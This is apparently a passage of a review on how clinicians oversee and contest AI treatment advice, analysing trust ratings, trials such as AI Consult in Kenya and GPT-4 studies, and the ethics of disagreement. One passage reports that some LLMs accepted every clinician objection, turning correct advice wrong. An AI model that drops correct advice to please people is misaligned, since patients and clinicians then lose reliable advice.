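| Decision log | Choices, clicks and times | Why the clinician made them, unless the log asks |

Interviews can contradict scores. Participants rated the usefulness of the LLM's summaries at an average of 78 out of 100, but one chief physician called them "boilerplate". Another had noticed the LLM flagging a digestive disease when the patient's record showed a zero for it, a fault that a developer can fix but could not have learned of from the score.

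Logged behaviour can also have more than one explanation. In AICare's screen recordings, nine senior participants hovered over points on the risk chart 2.13 times on average, compared with 0.60 for three junior participants. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the experts were testing the AI's logic, but the hovering may also reflect difficulty reading the chart, which several participants found cluttered or overwhelming.

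The paper defines juniors as people with up to five years' experience, but its group sizes match its list of participants only if two people with more experience count as junior. These are most likely the two nurses, who had 11 to 15 years' experience. The recordings may therefore show a difference between doctors and nurses rather than between levels of experience.

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues in 2022, covers early, small-scale studies of AI decision support in live clinical use. Under the guideline, researchers should describe the users and their training, the system's errors and malfunctions, its usability, and how users' performance changes as they learn. They should also report how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its recommendations, and whether they changed their minds because of it. The guideline sets no minimum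 standard for these results, so researchers can follow it fully and still find that oversight was poor.

The evaluations discussed here used past or written cases, so DECIDE-AI does not strictly apply to them. Its questions about disagreement are still a useful check, and most of these evaluations leave them unanswered.

### Can clinicians find grounds for a challenge?

The evaluation of *CHORAL* is unusual because it included direct questions to clinicians about contestability. The system uses phone and sensor data and patients' symptom reports to predict how their mental health will change over about two weeks. This is prognosis, and the clinicians did not choose a treatment. Separate LLM agents assess depression, anxiety, stress and sleep. A fifth agent combines their assessments, and the first four then review the result and can ask for changes.

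Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians took part, 14 of them still in specialist training. Each reviewed reports on four students from an existing research dataset whose conditions had followed different courses, such as deterioration or recovery. The full system wrote two of the reports, and a single LLM agent that received the same summary of patient data wrote the other two. After each report, the clinicians answered questions on a seven-point scale.

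The table lists the six questions about contestability and reliance. The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equivalent. The *q* value corrects for asking several questions, and the researchers treated values below .05 as significant.

| What clinicians rated | Single agent | *CHORAL* | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the assessment to its evidence | 5.20 | 5.55 | .071 | .086 |
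| Identifying alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 | .001 | .006 |
| Finding grounds for a challenge | 4.45 | 5.07 | .003 | .008 |
| Relying on the system as a clinical reference | 4.34 | 4.68 | .064 | .086 |
| Telling what to trust from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 | .021 | .042 |
| Low risk of an inappropriate judgement | 5.32 | 5.43 | .265 | .265 |

The largest difference, for alternative interpretations, is the least surprising because only the full system could display disagreements between agents, and clinicians who noticed this feature would naturally rate it higher. The rating for grounds to challenge is more informative, and the interviews help to explain it. One clinician said that with the single agent they had to work out which part of the reasoning they disagreed with. Another said that the full system let them make a specific objection: "I think this interpretation is too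 strong for the evidence we have."

The single agent already scored 5.20 for traceability, which left less room for improvement. Both systems cited evidence by item number, and almost all the citations were valid. The gain was clearer for seeing what someone might dispute. This suggests that clinicians need more than links to sources to contest a recommendation, but the cause can't be isolated because the systems also differed in how they searched the patient's history and what they displayed.

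Clinicians rated the amount and organisation of information slightly lower for the full system, which showed extra material (4.50 against 4.70, not a significant difference). Several would not read the whole exchange between agents during a visit and wanted to see only the disagreements, the changes and what remained unresolved.

Clinicians could not fully contest the reports, because the researchers had generated them in advance and objections could not change them. The ratings show that clinicians felt better equipped to object, but did not measure whether they objected to the right things. The researchers don't report checking whether clinicians challenged the predictions that turned out to be wrong, although the dataset contained the students' later symptoms, which would have made this possible.

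That check matters because the predictions were often wrong. When the full system predicted that a student's currently low symptoms or sleep problems would become high, it was right 29% of the time. It also missed 60% of the deteriorations that did happen. The single agent did worse on both measures.

### More confidence, but not clearly more accuracy

Zhu and colleagues went further by asking participants for a decision on every case. They deliberately included cases that AICare's model had got wrong, and warned participants that errors were possible. These mistakes were probably more realistic than invented ones.

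With AICare, participants' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale (*p* = .018), and their workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100 (*p* = .023). The paper reports accuracy only for the eight participants at one hospital. Their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% (from 25 to 29 correct answers out of 40), but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = .619). The study therefore can't establish whether the extra confidence was justified.

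Results for the junior participants are more worrying, though there were very few of them. The three at this hospital got 11 of 15 cases right without AICare and 9 of 15 with it, and took 111 seconds per case without it and 75 with it. Among all seven juniors in the study, confidence rose from 3.00 to 3.69. None of these differences is statistically significant, but together they fit a pattern in which people work faster and feel more confident without making better decisions. Evaluators who relied on a usability questionnaire could easily mistake that pattern for success.

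Zhu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the cases the model got right and the cases it got wrong. This would have been the most useful comparison, and without it readers can't tell how often participants caught the model's errors. The numbers would have been small anyway, because according to the paper the model was right on eight of the ten cases at this hospital, so each participant saw about one wrong prediction with AICare. The figure of eight is itself uncertain, because the model's other published results fit a set of ten patients with three deaths, while the paper lists five deaths at this hospital.

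One attending physician who was interviewed usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, but the model gave more weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this "opened up my thinking" and would lead her to check the literature. That is a good response to a surprising output, provided that she does check, because a persuasive but mistaken weighting could have the same effect on her thinking.

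### What small panels of experts can tell developers

Bâra and Oprea asked five psychologists to rate the recommendations from SCEPTER, the literature-search system. The psychologists rated trustworthiness 4.8 out of 5 and time saved 5.0. To rate time saved, they had to compare the output with a manual review of the literature, but Bâra and Oprea don't describe anyone doing or timing such a review. The score is therefore a guess, though a plausible one, since few psychologists could search hundreds of papers for one student.

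The psychologists rated the usefulness of a stripped-down version at 2.1, an intermediate one at 4.3 and the full system at 4.9, so they did not simply give everything high marks. This is reasonable evidence that the filtering made the output more useful to them. It doesn't show that the system deserved their trust, because the paper doesn't report how many of the roughly 450 recommendations the system produced for its 150 cases were wrong. If all of them were sound, a trust rating of 4.8 was appropriate, but the psychologists had no errors to catch.

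*EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts patients with endometrial cancer into four risk groups, which doctors use to plan treatment. Fixed rules enforce the most important parts of the guideline. For example, a patient whose tumour has a mutation in the *POLE* gene belongs in the low-risk group even if the tumour looks aggressive under the microscope. Three gynaecological oncologists reviewed 20 outputs, each with a record of the rule and the guideline passage behind it. All three gave the fixed rules 5 out of 5 for trust.

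That trust is justified for the rules, but most of the danger lies in the earlier step of identifying the type of tumour, because the rules can't correct a mistake there. The system's risk groups were right for 98.6% of patients when it had direct results from DNA tests, but for only 85.2% when it had to infer the type from gene activity. In a separate group of 95 patients, it made 15 errors, all in patients whose tumour type it had identified differently from the reference. Fourteen of the errors put a high-risk patient in a lower group. In such a case, a clinician would see a clear record of the guideline applied to the wrong type of tumour.

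The oncologists noticed part of this problem and asked the developers to flag more prominently the cases where the system had inferred the tumour type, so that a person would always review them. This request probably mattered more to patients than the score of 5. The session has other limits, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge by calling the feedback preliminary. Two of the three oncologists work at the same hospital as some of the authors. The questionnaire also asked whether the risk groups were correct, but the published summary gives no score for that question.

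*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had more cases but again only three raters. It compared a model that can use outside tools, such as a literature search, with the same model without tools and with an older model. The 315 cases came mostly from exams and textbooks, and 115 concerned treatment. The physicians did not know which model had produced which answer, though a visible literature search must often have revealed it.

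Seeing the sources a model looked up can help physicians check the reasons for its recommendation. In one example, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma has a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first choice. With tools, it looked up a guideline, found that adenosine can narrow the airways of people with asthma, and recommended verapamil instead.

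On treatment cases, the physicians preferred the reasoning of the model with tools 89.6% of the time. They ranked its final answer first among three models in 52.2% of the same cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the reasoning comparison involved only two models. Still, physicians evidently found its reasoning convincing in many cases where they preferred another model's plan.

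Yan and colleagues call the ranking of final answers "behavioral trust", but no physician acted on an answer. They also report some over-reliance, which they define as ranking a wrong answer first. This definition is too broad because the physicians had to rank all three answers. If all three were wrong, even a physician who would have rejected them all counts as over-relying on AI.

The table compares the five evaluations.

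| Evaluation | Design | Specialists | Comparison | Deliberately wrong advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CHORAL* | Ratings and interviews on four prognosis cases | 22 psychiatry clinicians | A single LLM agent | None described | Easier to see alternatives and find grounds for a challenge |
| Zhu and colleagues | Risk judgements on ten cases, scales, recordings and interviews | 16, including nurses and students | The same task without AI | Yes, cases the model had got wrong | More confidence and less workload, no significant change in accuracy |
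| Bâra and Oprea | Ratings of recommendations for up to 150 cases | 5 psychologists | Two simpler versions, for usefulness only | None described | Trust of 4.8 out of 5 |
| Dai and colleagues | Ratings of 20 outputs | 3 gynaecological oncologists | None | None described | Trust of 5 out of 5 in the fixed rules |
| Yan and colleagues | Rankings of reasoning and answers on 315 cases | 3 physicians | The same model without tools, and an older model | None added, but some answers were wrong | Reasoning with tools preferred in 89.6% of treatment cases |

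### Why high trust is not evidence of good oversight

Two clinicians can give a system the same trust rating but differ in how many of its errors they catch. Suppose both rate their trust at 5 out of 7, which is reasonable for a system whose advice is right nine times out of ten. If one accepts every recommendation while the other checks each one against the record and catches most of the errors, only the second protects patients from wrong advice.

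Trust can even reduce checking. Seeing the agents disagree helped some clinicians check the data, but it gave one who reviewed the reports from *CHORAL* a reason to check less. That clinician probably wouldn't read every exchange between the agents, though they said it was reassuring to know that the answer "was checked from several angles". All the agents run on the same LLM, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent specialists.

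Clinicians also tend to judge what the system shows them. The oncologists could see that EndoGov had applied the right rule, but the record contained less information to help them judge whether it had the right tumour type. In a 2026 survey on AI in acute care, 79% of respondents said that understanding an AI's outputs would increase their trust, while 47% thought AI was reliable. Clearer explanations may therefore raise trust, but a survey of general attitudes can't show whether the advice is trustworthy.

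Low trust is no better as evidence, because a clinician who distrusts a system may reject its good advice along with the bad, as the ear specialists often did when they disagreed with the AI. Developers still have reason to measure trust, because clinicians will ignore even accurate software if they distrust it.

For oversight, it matters whether clinicians trust better advice more. The AICare study offers weak evidence that they do. Kidney specialists at the two hospitals rated their trust in AICare at 5.54 and 5.07 out of 7, while obstetricians rated theirs at 4.42. The kidney model was also more accurate. Given one patient who later died and one who survived, it would assign the higher risk to the patient who died about 90% of the time. The obstetric model scored 74% on the equivalent test. But there were only three obstetricians, and they also disliked how poorly the advice fitted their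 practice, so accuracy may have had little to do with the difference in trust.

Researchers could test more directly whether clinicians can tell right recommendations from wrong ones by asking for a trust rating after each one and comparing the two sets of ratings. A difference would show that clinicians can tell them apart, but not that they acted on their doubts or that an objection would have improved the advice.

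### A better test of oversight

None of the five evaluations does all three things a direct test would do: put known errors into the advice, record what clinicians object to, and check whether each revision improved the advice.

Researchers would start with past cases for which an expert panel has scored the treatment options. They would then alter some of the sound recommendations to include the kinds of errors real systems make, such as an overlooked contraindication, an outdated guideline, a wrong tumour type or evidence graded too highly. The record should contain enough information to expose most of these errors, and researchers should count those it can't expose separately.

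The test also needs sound recommendations that look unusual. Without them, a clinician could score well by objecting to anything unfamiliar.

Showing each clinician only one or two errors is too few to estimate how often that person catches them. Even a clinician who catches seven errors out of ten could have a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%. Results from a group are steadier. If 20 clinicians each review 30 recommendations, including six wrong ones, the study has 120 chances to catch an error. But an error in every fifth recommendation may make people more watchful than they would be at work. Some participants should see a long run of good advice first, because that is when attention is likely to slip.

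The software should log the clinician's first plan, the AI's advice, any objection in the clinician's words, the system's reply and the final decision. The clinician should also mark what the objection is about, such as a patient fact, evidence or the patient's preference. Specialists who don't know which recommendations contain errors can then judge whether each objection is sound. Their review is necessary because a clinician may reject a wrong dose for a bad reason, and a system that learns from that reason could give worse advice about the next patient.

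The panel would then score the recommendation before and after each objection, without knowing which version came first.

| Advice before the objection | Advice after it | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The objection corrected an error |
| Wrong | Unchanged | The system failed to respond to an error |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | The revision did not solve the problem |
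| Right | Unchanged | The system withstood a mistaken objection |
| Right | Wrong | The objection made the advice worse |

Where several treatments are acceptable, researchers would compare the panel's scores for the two versions instead.

A hypothetical example shows why researchers need every row. Suppose the 20 clinicians object to 84 of the 120 wrong recommendations and 48 of the 480 right ones. One system checks each objection against the patient's record and the evidence before it changes anything, while the other accepts every objection. The example assumes that accepting a good objection always produces right advice.

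| Result | System that checks objections | System that accepts every objection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 60 | 84 |
| Right recommendations made wrong | 12 | 48 |
| Wrong recommendations remaining | 72 | 84 |

The second system corrects more errors and never refuses a clinician, so it might well score higher for usefulness and trust, but it also leaves more patients with wrong advice. Lopez and colleagues found that some LLMs behaved much like this when clinicians disputed their diagnoses. Researchers can script objections, some sound and some mistaken, so that every system faces the same challenges.

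A control group should see the same recommendations but have only an ordinary override button. If the control group's final decisions are just as good, being able to contest the advice did not improve decisions for these patients, though corrections might still help later ones. To measure that later benefit, researchers would have to test any lasting change on cases that played no part in the objection. They should also record how long each objection takes.

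Researchers should plant errors only in simulations or past cases, where they can't harm anyone. In live use, a hospital can regularly sample accepted recommendations, overrides and revisions for specialists to review. The sample must include accepted recommendations because an error that every clinician missed leaves no objection in the log.

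## Does AI advice under clinician control improve care?

Reviewing a sample of live decisions can show whether clinicians catch bad advice, but not whether patients end up healthier. Studies of AI advice measure four outcomes, and a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in another:

- agreement with the AI, or how often clinicians do what it recommends;
- adherence to guidelines, or how often their plans match published guidance;
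- quality of the plan, or how well it suits this patient in the judgement of experts;
- patient health, or whether the patient recovers, gets worse or dies.

### How a justified rejection affects each outcome

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a two-centimetre nodule in the upper part of a lung. Such a nodule has a high chance of being cancer. An immediate biopsy may be right for someone unlikely to return for follow-up, but repeat scans may be better for a patient with little time left to live.

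Suppose an AI system and a guideline both recommend a biopsy for 100 patients with such nodules, but ten of them are too ill from other conditions to benefit. The table compares three doctors who each treat a group like this.

| Outcome | Accepts every recommendation | Rejects the ten unsuitable biopsies | Rejects ten suitable biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 90% | 90% |
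| Adherence to the guideline | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Plans that suit the patient | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| Effect on patients | Ten have a biopsy that cannot help them | None has a useless biopsy or misses a useful one | Ten have a useless biopsy and ten miss a useful one |

The second doctor scores lower than the first on agreement and adherence but does better for the patients. The third doctor scores the same as the second on both measures but does the most harm. If the guideline listed short life expectancy as an exception, the second doctor's rejections would count as adherent, but no guideline can list every exception.

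### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

Few studies of AI advice follow patients for long enough to measure their health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did. The trial took place at 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private company, runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care in Kenya and often have no senior colleague to consult.

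The trial tested AI Consult, a tool inside the clinics' electronic record. As a clinical officer fills in the record, GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, automatically checks the entries. A green signal means it found no problem, yellow means a minor issue, and red means a critical concern. The officer can read the advice and then accept, change or ignore it.

The researchers randomised the 103 clinical officers instead of the patients, because an officer could apply what they learned from the AI with one patient to the next. Fifty-two officers had AI Consult, and 51 used the same record system without it. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis covers 9,347 of them.

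The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew whether the clinical officer had used AI. Most of these events concern patient health, but deciding that a diagnosis was missed or a prescription was inappropriate partly means judging the clinical officer's plan.

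An adjusted odds ratio below 1 in the table means the event was less likely with AI Consult, after allowing for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Result | With AI Consult | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
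| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic treatment, patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Malaria drug without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) | 0.76 (0.17–3.43) |
| Treatment started for newly diagnosed high blood pressure | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) | 0.68 (0.37–1.23) |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult in the raw figures, but the adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with AI Consult, while at another, 585 of 675 saw one without it. If some clinics treat sicker patients, the raw figures partly reflect that difference. AI Consult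 may have helped a little, but the trial doesn't establish that it did, and a large benefit is unlikely.

### Why the trial says little about rare outcomes

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, so it was likely to miss a smaller benefit. It provides even less evidence on deaths and hospital admissions, because there were only 31 in total. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of five or six between the groups, and the actual gap was three. The interval for the effect on these events runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to a 94% increase.

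If AI Consult prevents one in five of these events, a trial of 100,000 patients would have about 183 events without it and 146 with it, on average. That difference of 37 is roughly twice what chance would typically produce, so a trial of that size might barely detect it. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that also suggest detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend their trial.

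Rare harms are equally hard to rule out. Independent reviewers linked none of the serious events to AI Consult. But even if it caused no serious events among the 4,693 patients, the true rate of such harm could be as high as about one in 1,600. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, for whom good or bad advice might matter most.

Individual stories can't fill this gap, but they can show effects that may not be visible in an average. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would otherwise have sent the baby home. If the tool makes such a difference for one patient in several thousand, the trial would almost certainly have missed it. A heart defect may also take longer than 14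 days to cause a treatment failure.

### Better plans and ignored alerts

The clearest benefit was in the panel's ratings of records from 2,000 visits. The odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as great with AI Consult (interval 1.25 to 2.34). Ratings for the diagnosis and the completeness of the notes improved by similar amounts.

These ratings describe what the clinical officers wrote, and the interface let them copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a fuller written plan doesn't always mean different treatment. The paper states that panel members didn't know which group a patient belonged to when they judged treatment failure, but it doesn't say whether this was also true when the notes were rated. A rater who had read many notes might have recognised the AI's wording.

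The prescribing results don't confirm that treatment improved, though most come from too few patients to rule out an improvement. The antibiotic comparison, for example, covers 315 people with fever. In an analysis the researchers added after the trial, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run. Clinical officers may have prescribed cheaper antibiotics rather than fewer.

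An earlier study of an almost identical tool at the same company also found better decisions. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that the study found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across nearly 40,000 visits. Those results concern the quality of care, as does the University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The headline is fair, but a reader could easily take it to mean that patients did better.

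The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases.

These totals imply that the panel judged between 11% and 35% of the departures justified. Clinical officers departed from the advice, fully or partly, in 805 cases. The panel approved 89 of these departures if it approved every case of full compliance, and 284 if it approved none of those cases. The true figure is probably near the lower end, because most of the advice was good and following it would usually be justified.

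The clinical officers therefore seem to have set aside a lot of sound advice, which may help explain why better advice did so little for patients. But the panel wasn't present when the officers saw patients, so it could have missed good reasons for setting advice aside. For example, an officer might have skipped a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it, and not written that down.

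Several other things could have hidden a benefit. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so they had less room to improve than clinicians elsewhere. Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could have discussed what they had learned from the AI. Most patients with common infections recover regardless of the treatment plan. Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a benchmark for one point in time, since newer models may do better than the version of GPT-4o they tested. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the analysis.

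### Scores on written cases

Studies with written cases can measure the quality of a plan more closely, because every clinician sees the same facts. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 US physicians to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4 (*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2025). The physicians had an hour for up to five cases, each with open questions about what to do next.

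Five experts wrote the marking scheme for each case, which gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. Two graders then marked each answer without knowing which group it came from. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it, a difference of 6.5 percentage points after adjustment. The scheme included more points than most physicians would think to write down, so a score of 43% isn't a failure.

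GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, based on five answers to each case. The confidence interval for the difference between the assisted physicians and GPT-4 alone runs from 9.0 points worse for the physicians to 7.2 points better, so the trial can't show whether their judgement improved on GPT-4's answers or made them worse.

The assisted physicians also spent about two minutes longer on each case and completed about 20 fewer cases. Some of their gain may come from the extra thought. The scoring scheme deducted nothing for wrong answers, so physicians lost no marks for copying GPT-4's mistakes, and longer answers had more chances to earn marks. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that length alone might explain the higher scores. OpenAI has since superseded GPT-4 several times, and newer models could produce a larger gain or longer answers.

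The benefit doesn't automatically carry over to other tasks. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, contrasts this trial with one on diagnosis, in which 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The review warns that differences in the tasks, the available information or the scoring could explain why the results differed.

### When the score is adherence to a guideline

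*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) measured adherence directly. The researchers, most of them at Google, used an LLM to turn articles from *BMJ Best Practice*, a medical reference work, into written cases with marking criteria. Nine primary care physicians then worked through 200 cases, one physician per case.

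Each physician first wrote a plan without AI. The physician then saw a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's models, which had searched the web and combined four drafts into one, and could revise the plan or keep it. Another Gemini model scored both versions on a four-point scale, without knowing which was which:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Matches the guidance, or is an equally appropriate alternative |
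| 3 | Not ideal but safe, such as leaving out routine monitoring |
| 2 | An important omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm |
| 1 | A dangerous error, such as an unsafe dose |

The share of plans that scored 4 rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. On specialist cases, which were outside the physicians' usual work, it doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. On ordinary clinic cases, the physicians left more of their plans unchanged and the gain was smaller.

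Most of the improvement came from adding steps the physicians had left out, such as tests, treatments and referrals. The scale penalises omissions more than extra tests, so it favours the long lists that LLMs tend to produce. A physician may leave out a test because it can wait until the next visit or costs more than the result is worth. After seeing the AI's list, the same physician might add the test and score higher without helping the patient.

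Unlike the GPT-4 trial, this study counted harmful changes. After seeing the AI's advice, physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in eight of the 200 cases, dropped a necessary test in seven, and dropped a necessary treatment, referral or follow-up in one. Only six plans scored lower afterward. At least two plans therefore got worse in some respect without scoring lower, either because other additions made up for the error or because it was too small to change the score.

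These figures don't show how many errors the AI's recommendations contained or how many of them the physicians caught. The paper describes one good catch, in which the AI recommended levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before tests had confirmed that the patient needed it. The physician left it out but accepted other suggestions. That decision lowered agreement with the AI but raised adherence to the guidance.

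The study's design leaves other explanations for the gain. No group revised its plans without AI, so part of the gain could come from taking a second look. Gemini models wrote the cases, gave the advice, scored the plans and identified the harmful changes, so they might miss the same problems at every step. The scoring model agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of 200 plans, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions using those same plans. AI wrote all 200 plans, and the physicians rated only one as dangerous, so it is largely unknown how well the model recognises a dangerous plan written by a physician.

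Adherence also depends on the guideline chosen. Bergamaschi and colleagues built 731 further pairs of cases from points on which the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice* disagree, so the same plan for the same patient can be adherent in one country but not in another. Guidance also changes over time. Of 283 US articles revised during the study period, 140 had substantive clinical changes, so a plan that departed from the old version might match the new one.

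### Argument-based advice for breast cancer

Clinicians tested software that lists arguments for and against each option long before LLMs could write those arguments. *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* (Patkar, Hurt and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment with 24 breast clinicians from British hospitals. They performed triple assessment, which combines an examination, imaging and a tissue sample to find out whether a patient has cancer, so this is mainly evidence about diagnosis. Each clinician worked both with and without the software. They departed from the guideline 60 times in 120 without it, and 16 times with it.

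In *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings* (Patkar, Acosta and colleagues, 2012), some of the same researchers moved on to treatment decisions in cancer team meetings. These meetings have crowded agendas, and the team can overlook relevant evidence. The researchers built MATE, an interactive system that advises the team based on that evidence, to bring the team's decisions closer to the guidance.

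A team meeting is a good place to contest such advice, because specialists can answer each other's objections and the patient's own clinician may know things that aren't in the record. But researchers can't tell from compliance alone whether a departure from the advice was an oversight or a sound decision, such as respecting a patient's refusal of chemotherapy. They also need to know the team's reasons and the patients' later health.

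### When clinicians stop opening the tool

Advice can't help a patient if the clinician never looks at it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a system built on several LLMs, in a busy emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Yesil doesn't describe the patients as randomised, so differences between the units could have affected the comparison.

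Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but use of the system fell from 68% to 30% during the study. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a physician would open it by 28%. At that rate, a physician who opened it for half of all patients at the start of a shift would open it for about one in five after four hours. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

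Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but departments may also get busier as a shift goes on, or physicians may be dealing with patients whose main decisions they have already made. Fatigue within a shift also doesn't explain why use fell over four weeks, since physicians presumably started each shift rested. They may have learned when the system was worth opening. The odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests they were deliberately choosing when to use it.

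AI Consult avoids part of this problem because it runs automatically, but clinical officers still followed only about a fifth of the reviewed red alerts in full. Low use also makes a benefit harder to detect. Suppose a tool prevents one in five treatment failures when clinicians use it, and they use it equally for all kinds of patients. It would prevent 13.6% of all failures at 68% use, but only 6% at 30% use. A trial at 30% use would need about five times as many patients to detect the effect as one at 68% use.

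## Who answers for a disagreement, and must the clinician give reasons?

If a patient is harmed after a clinician follows or rejects AI advice, someone may have to explain that choice to the patient, the hospital or a court. The standard for a good explanation depends partly on how clinicians should respond when they disagree with the software.

### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss an invented case. A 75-year-old with sudden breathlessness has a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient also has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. PE-TER, an imaginary system that performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr Parker, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely. Guidelines don't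 settle the matter, because small clots may not need treatment in people who bleed easily.

One option is to defer to the system. Pozzi and colleagues attribute the strongest version of this view to Bjerring and Busch, who hold that clinicians have an epistemic obligation to adopt a superior system's verdict. A clinician's experience may sometimes excuse a departure, but the clinician must then justify it. Grote and Berens argue more mildly that if a dermatologist and an algorithm are equally confident in different answers about skin cancer, deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable because it probably draws on several experts' opinions.

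Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often exaggerate how accurate medical AI is, and that accuracy is only one consideration. Dr Parker has seen the patient and heard their worries about bleeding, which PE-TER may be unable to take into account. She also has to explain the treatment to them. Deferring makes most sense when good evidence shows that a system does better than clinicians on similar patients and the clinician knows nothing relevant that the system lacks, but neither condition holds in Dr Parker's case.

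The opposite approach gives the clinician the final say, as the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association recommend. Pozzi and colleagues object that such guidance doesn't specify when overruling the AI is right, so a clinician who dislikes algorithms could reject a reliable one. They illustrate the danger with a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where a person overrode a computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries. They acknowledge a lack of documented cases like this in medical AI.

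They also argue, less convincingly, that this approach leaves no room for compromise. A clinician who has the right to overrule the system doesn't have to do so, and Dr Parker could keep the final say while accepting part of the advice. The case for following her judgement is strongest when she can name a fact that the system missed, as the pharmacist in the vancomycin study could with the infected knee.

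Kempt and Nagel propose a third approach, bringing in another physician whenever the AI contradicts the first one's diagnosis. Two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with software. Pozzi and colleagues think this is poorly suited to the lung clot case because treatment is urgent and the second physician might propose a third treatment.

*Agree to disagree* (Jongsma and Sand, 2022) had already identified another weakness in Kempt and Nagel's rule, which requires a second opinion when a physician and an AI system disagree. The two can also agree for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both be wrong. If disagreement needs a second physician, so does agreement, and the AI then saves no time. In the ear study, which concerns diagnosis rather than treatment, the rule would have required a second opinion in 499 of 1,300 assessments and still missed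 the 9 to 14 in which the clinician's first answer matched the AI's mistake. A second opinion is easier to defend when the decision can wait and an error would be hard to reverse.

### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues don't rule out any of these responses, but they reject the assumption that one side has to win. They propose asking where the disagreement comes from. The table applies their three sources of disagreement to the lung clot and adds a possible response to each.

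| Source of the disagreement | In this case | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as evidence | PE-TER may rely mainly on the scan, while Dr Parker has also examined the patient | Enter the missing facts, or gather more |
| How much the evidence weighs | They may give different weight to the earlier bleeding | Compare the risks of treating with the risks of waiting |
| Values | PE-TER's advice guards against a worse clot, and Dr Parker's against a bleed | Ask the patient which risk matters more to them |

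This is more useful than a rule about who wins, because each source requires a different objection. It also matches what clinicians did in the sepsis studies, where many accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected another.

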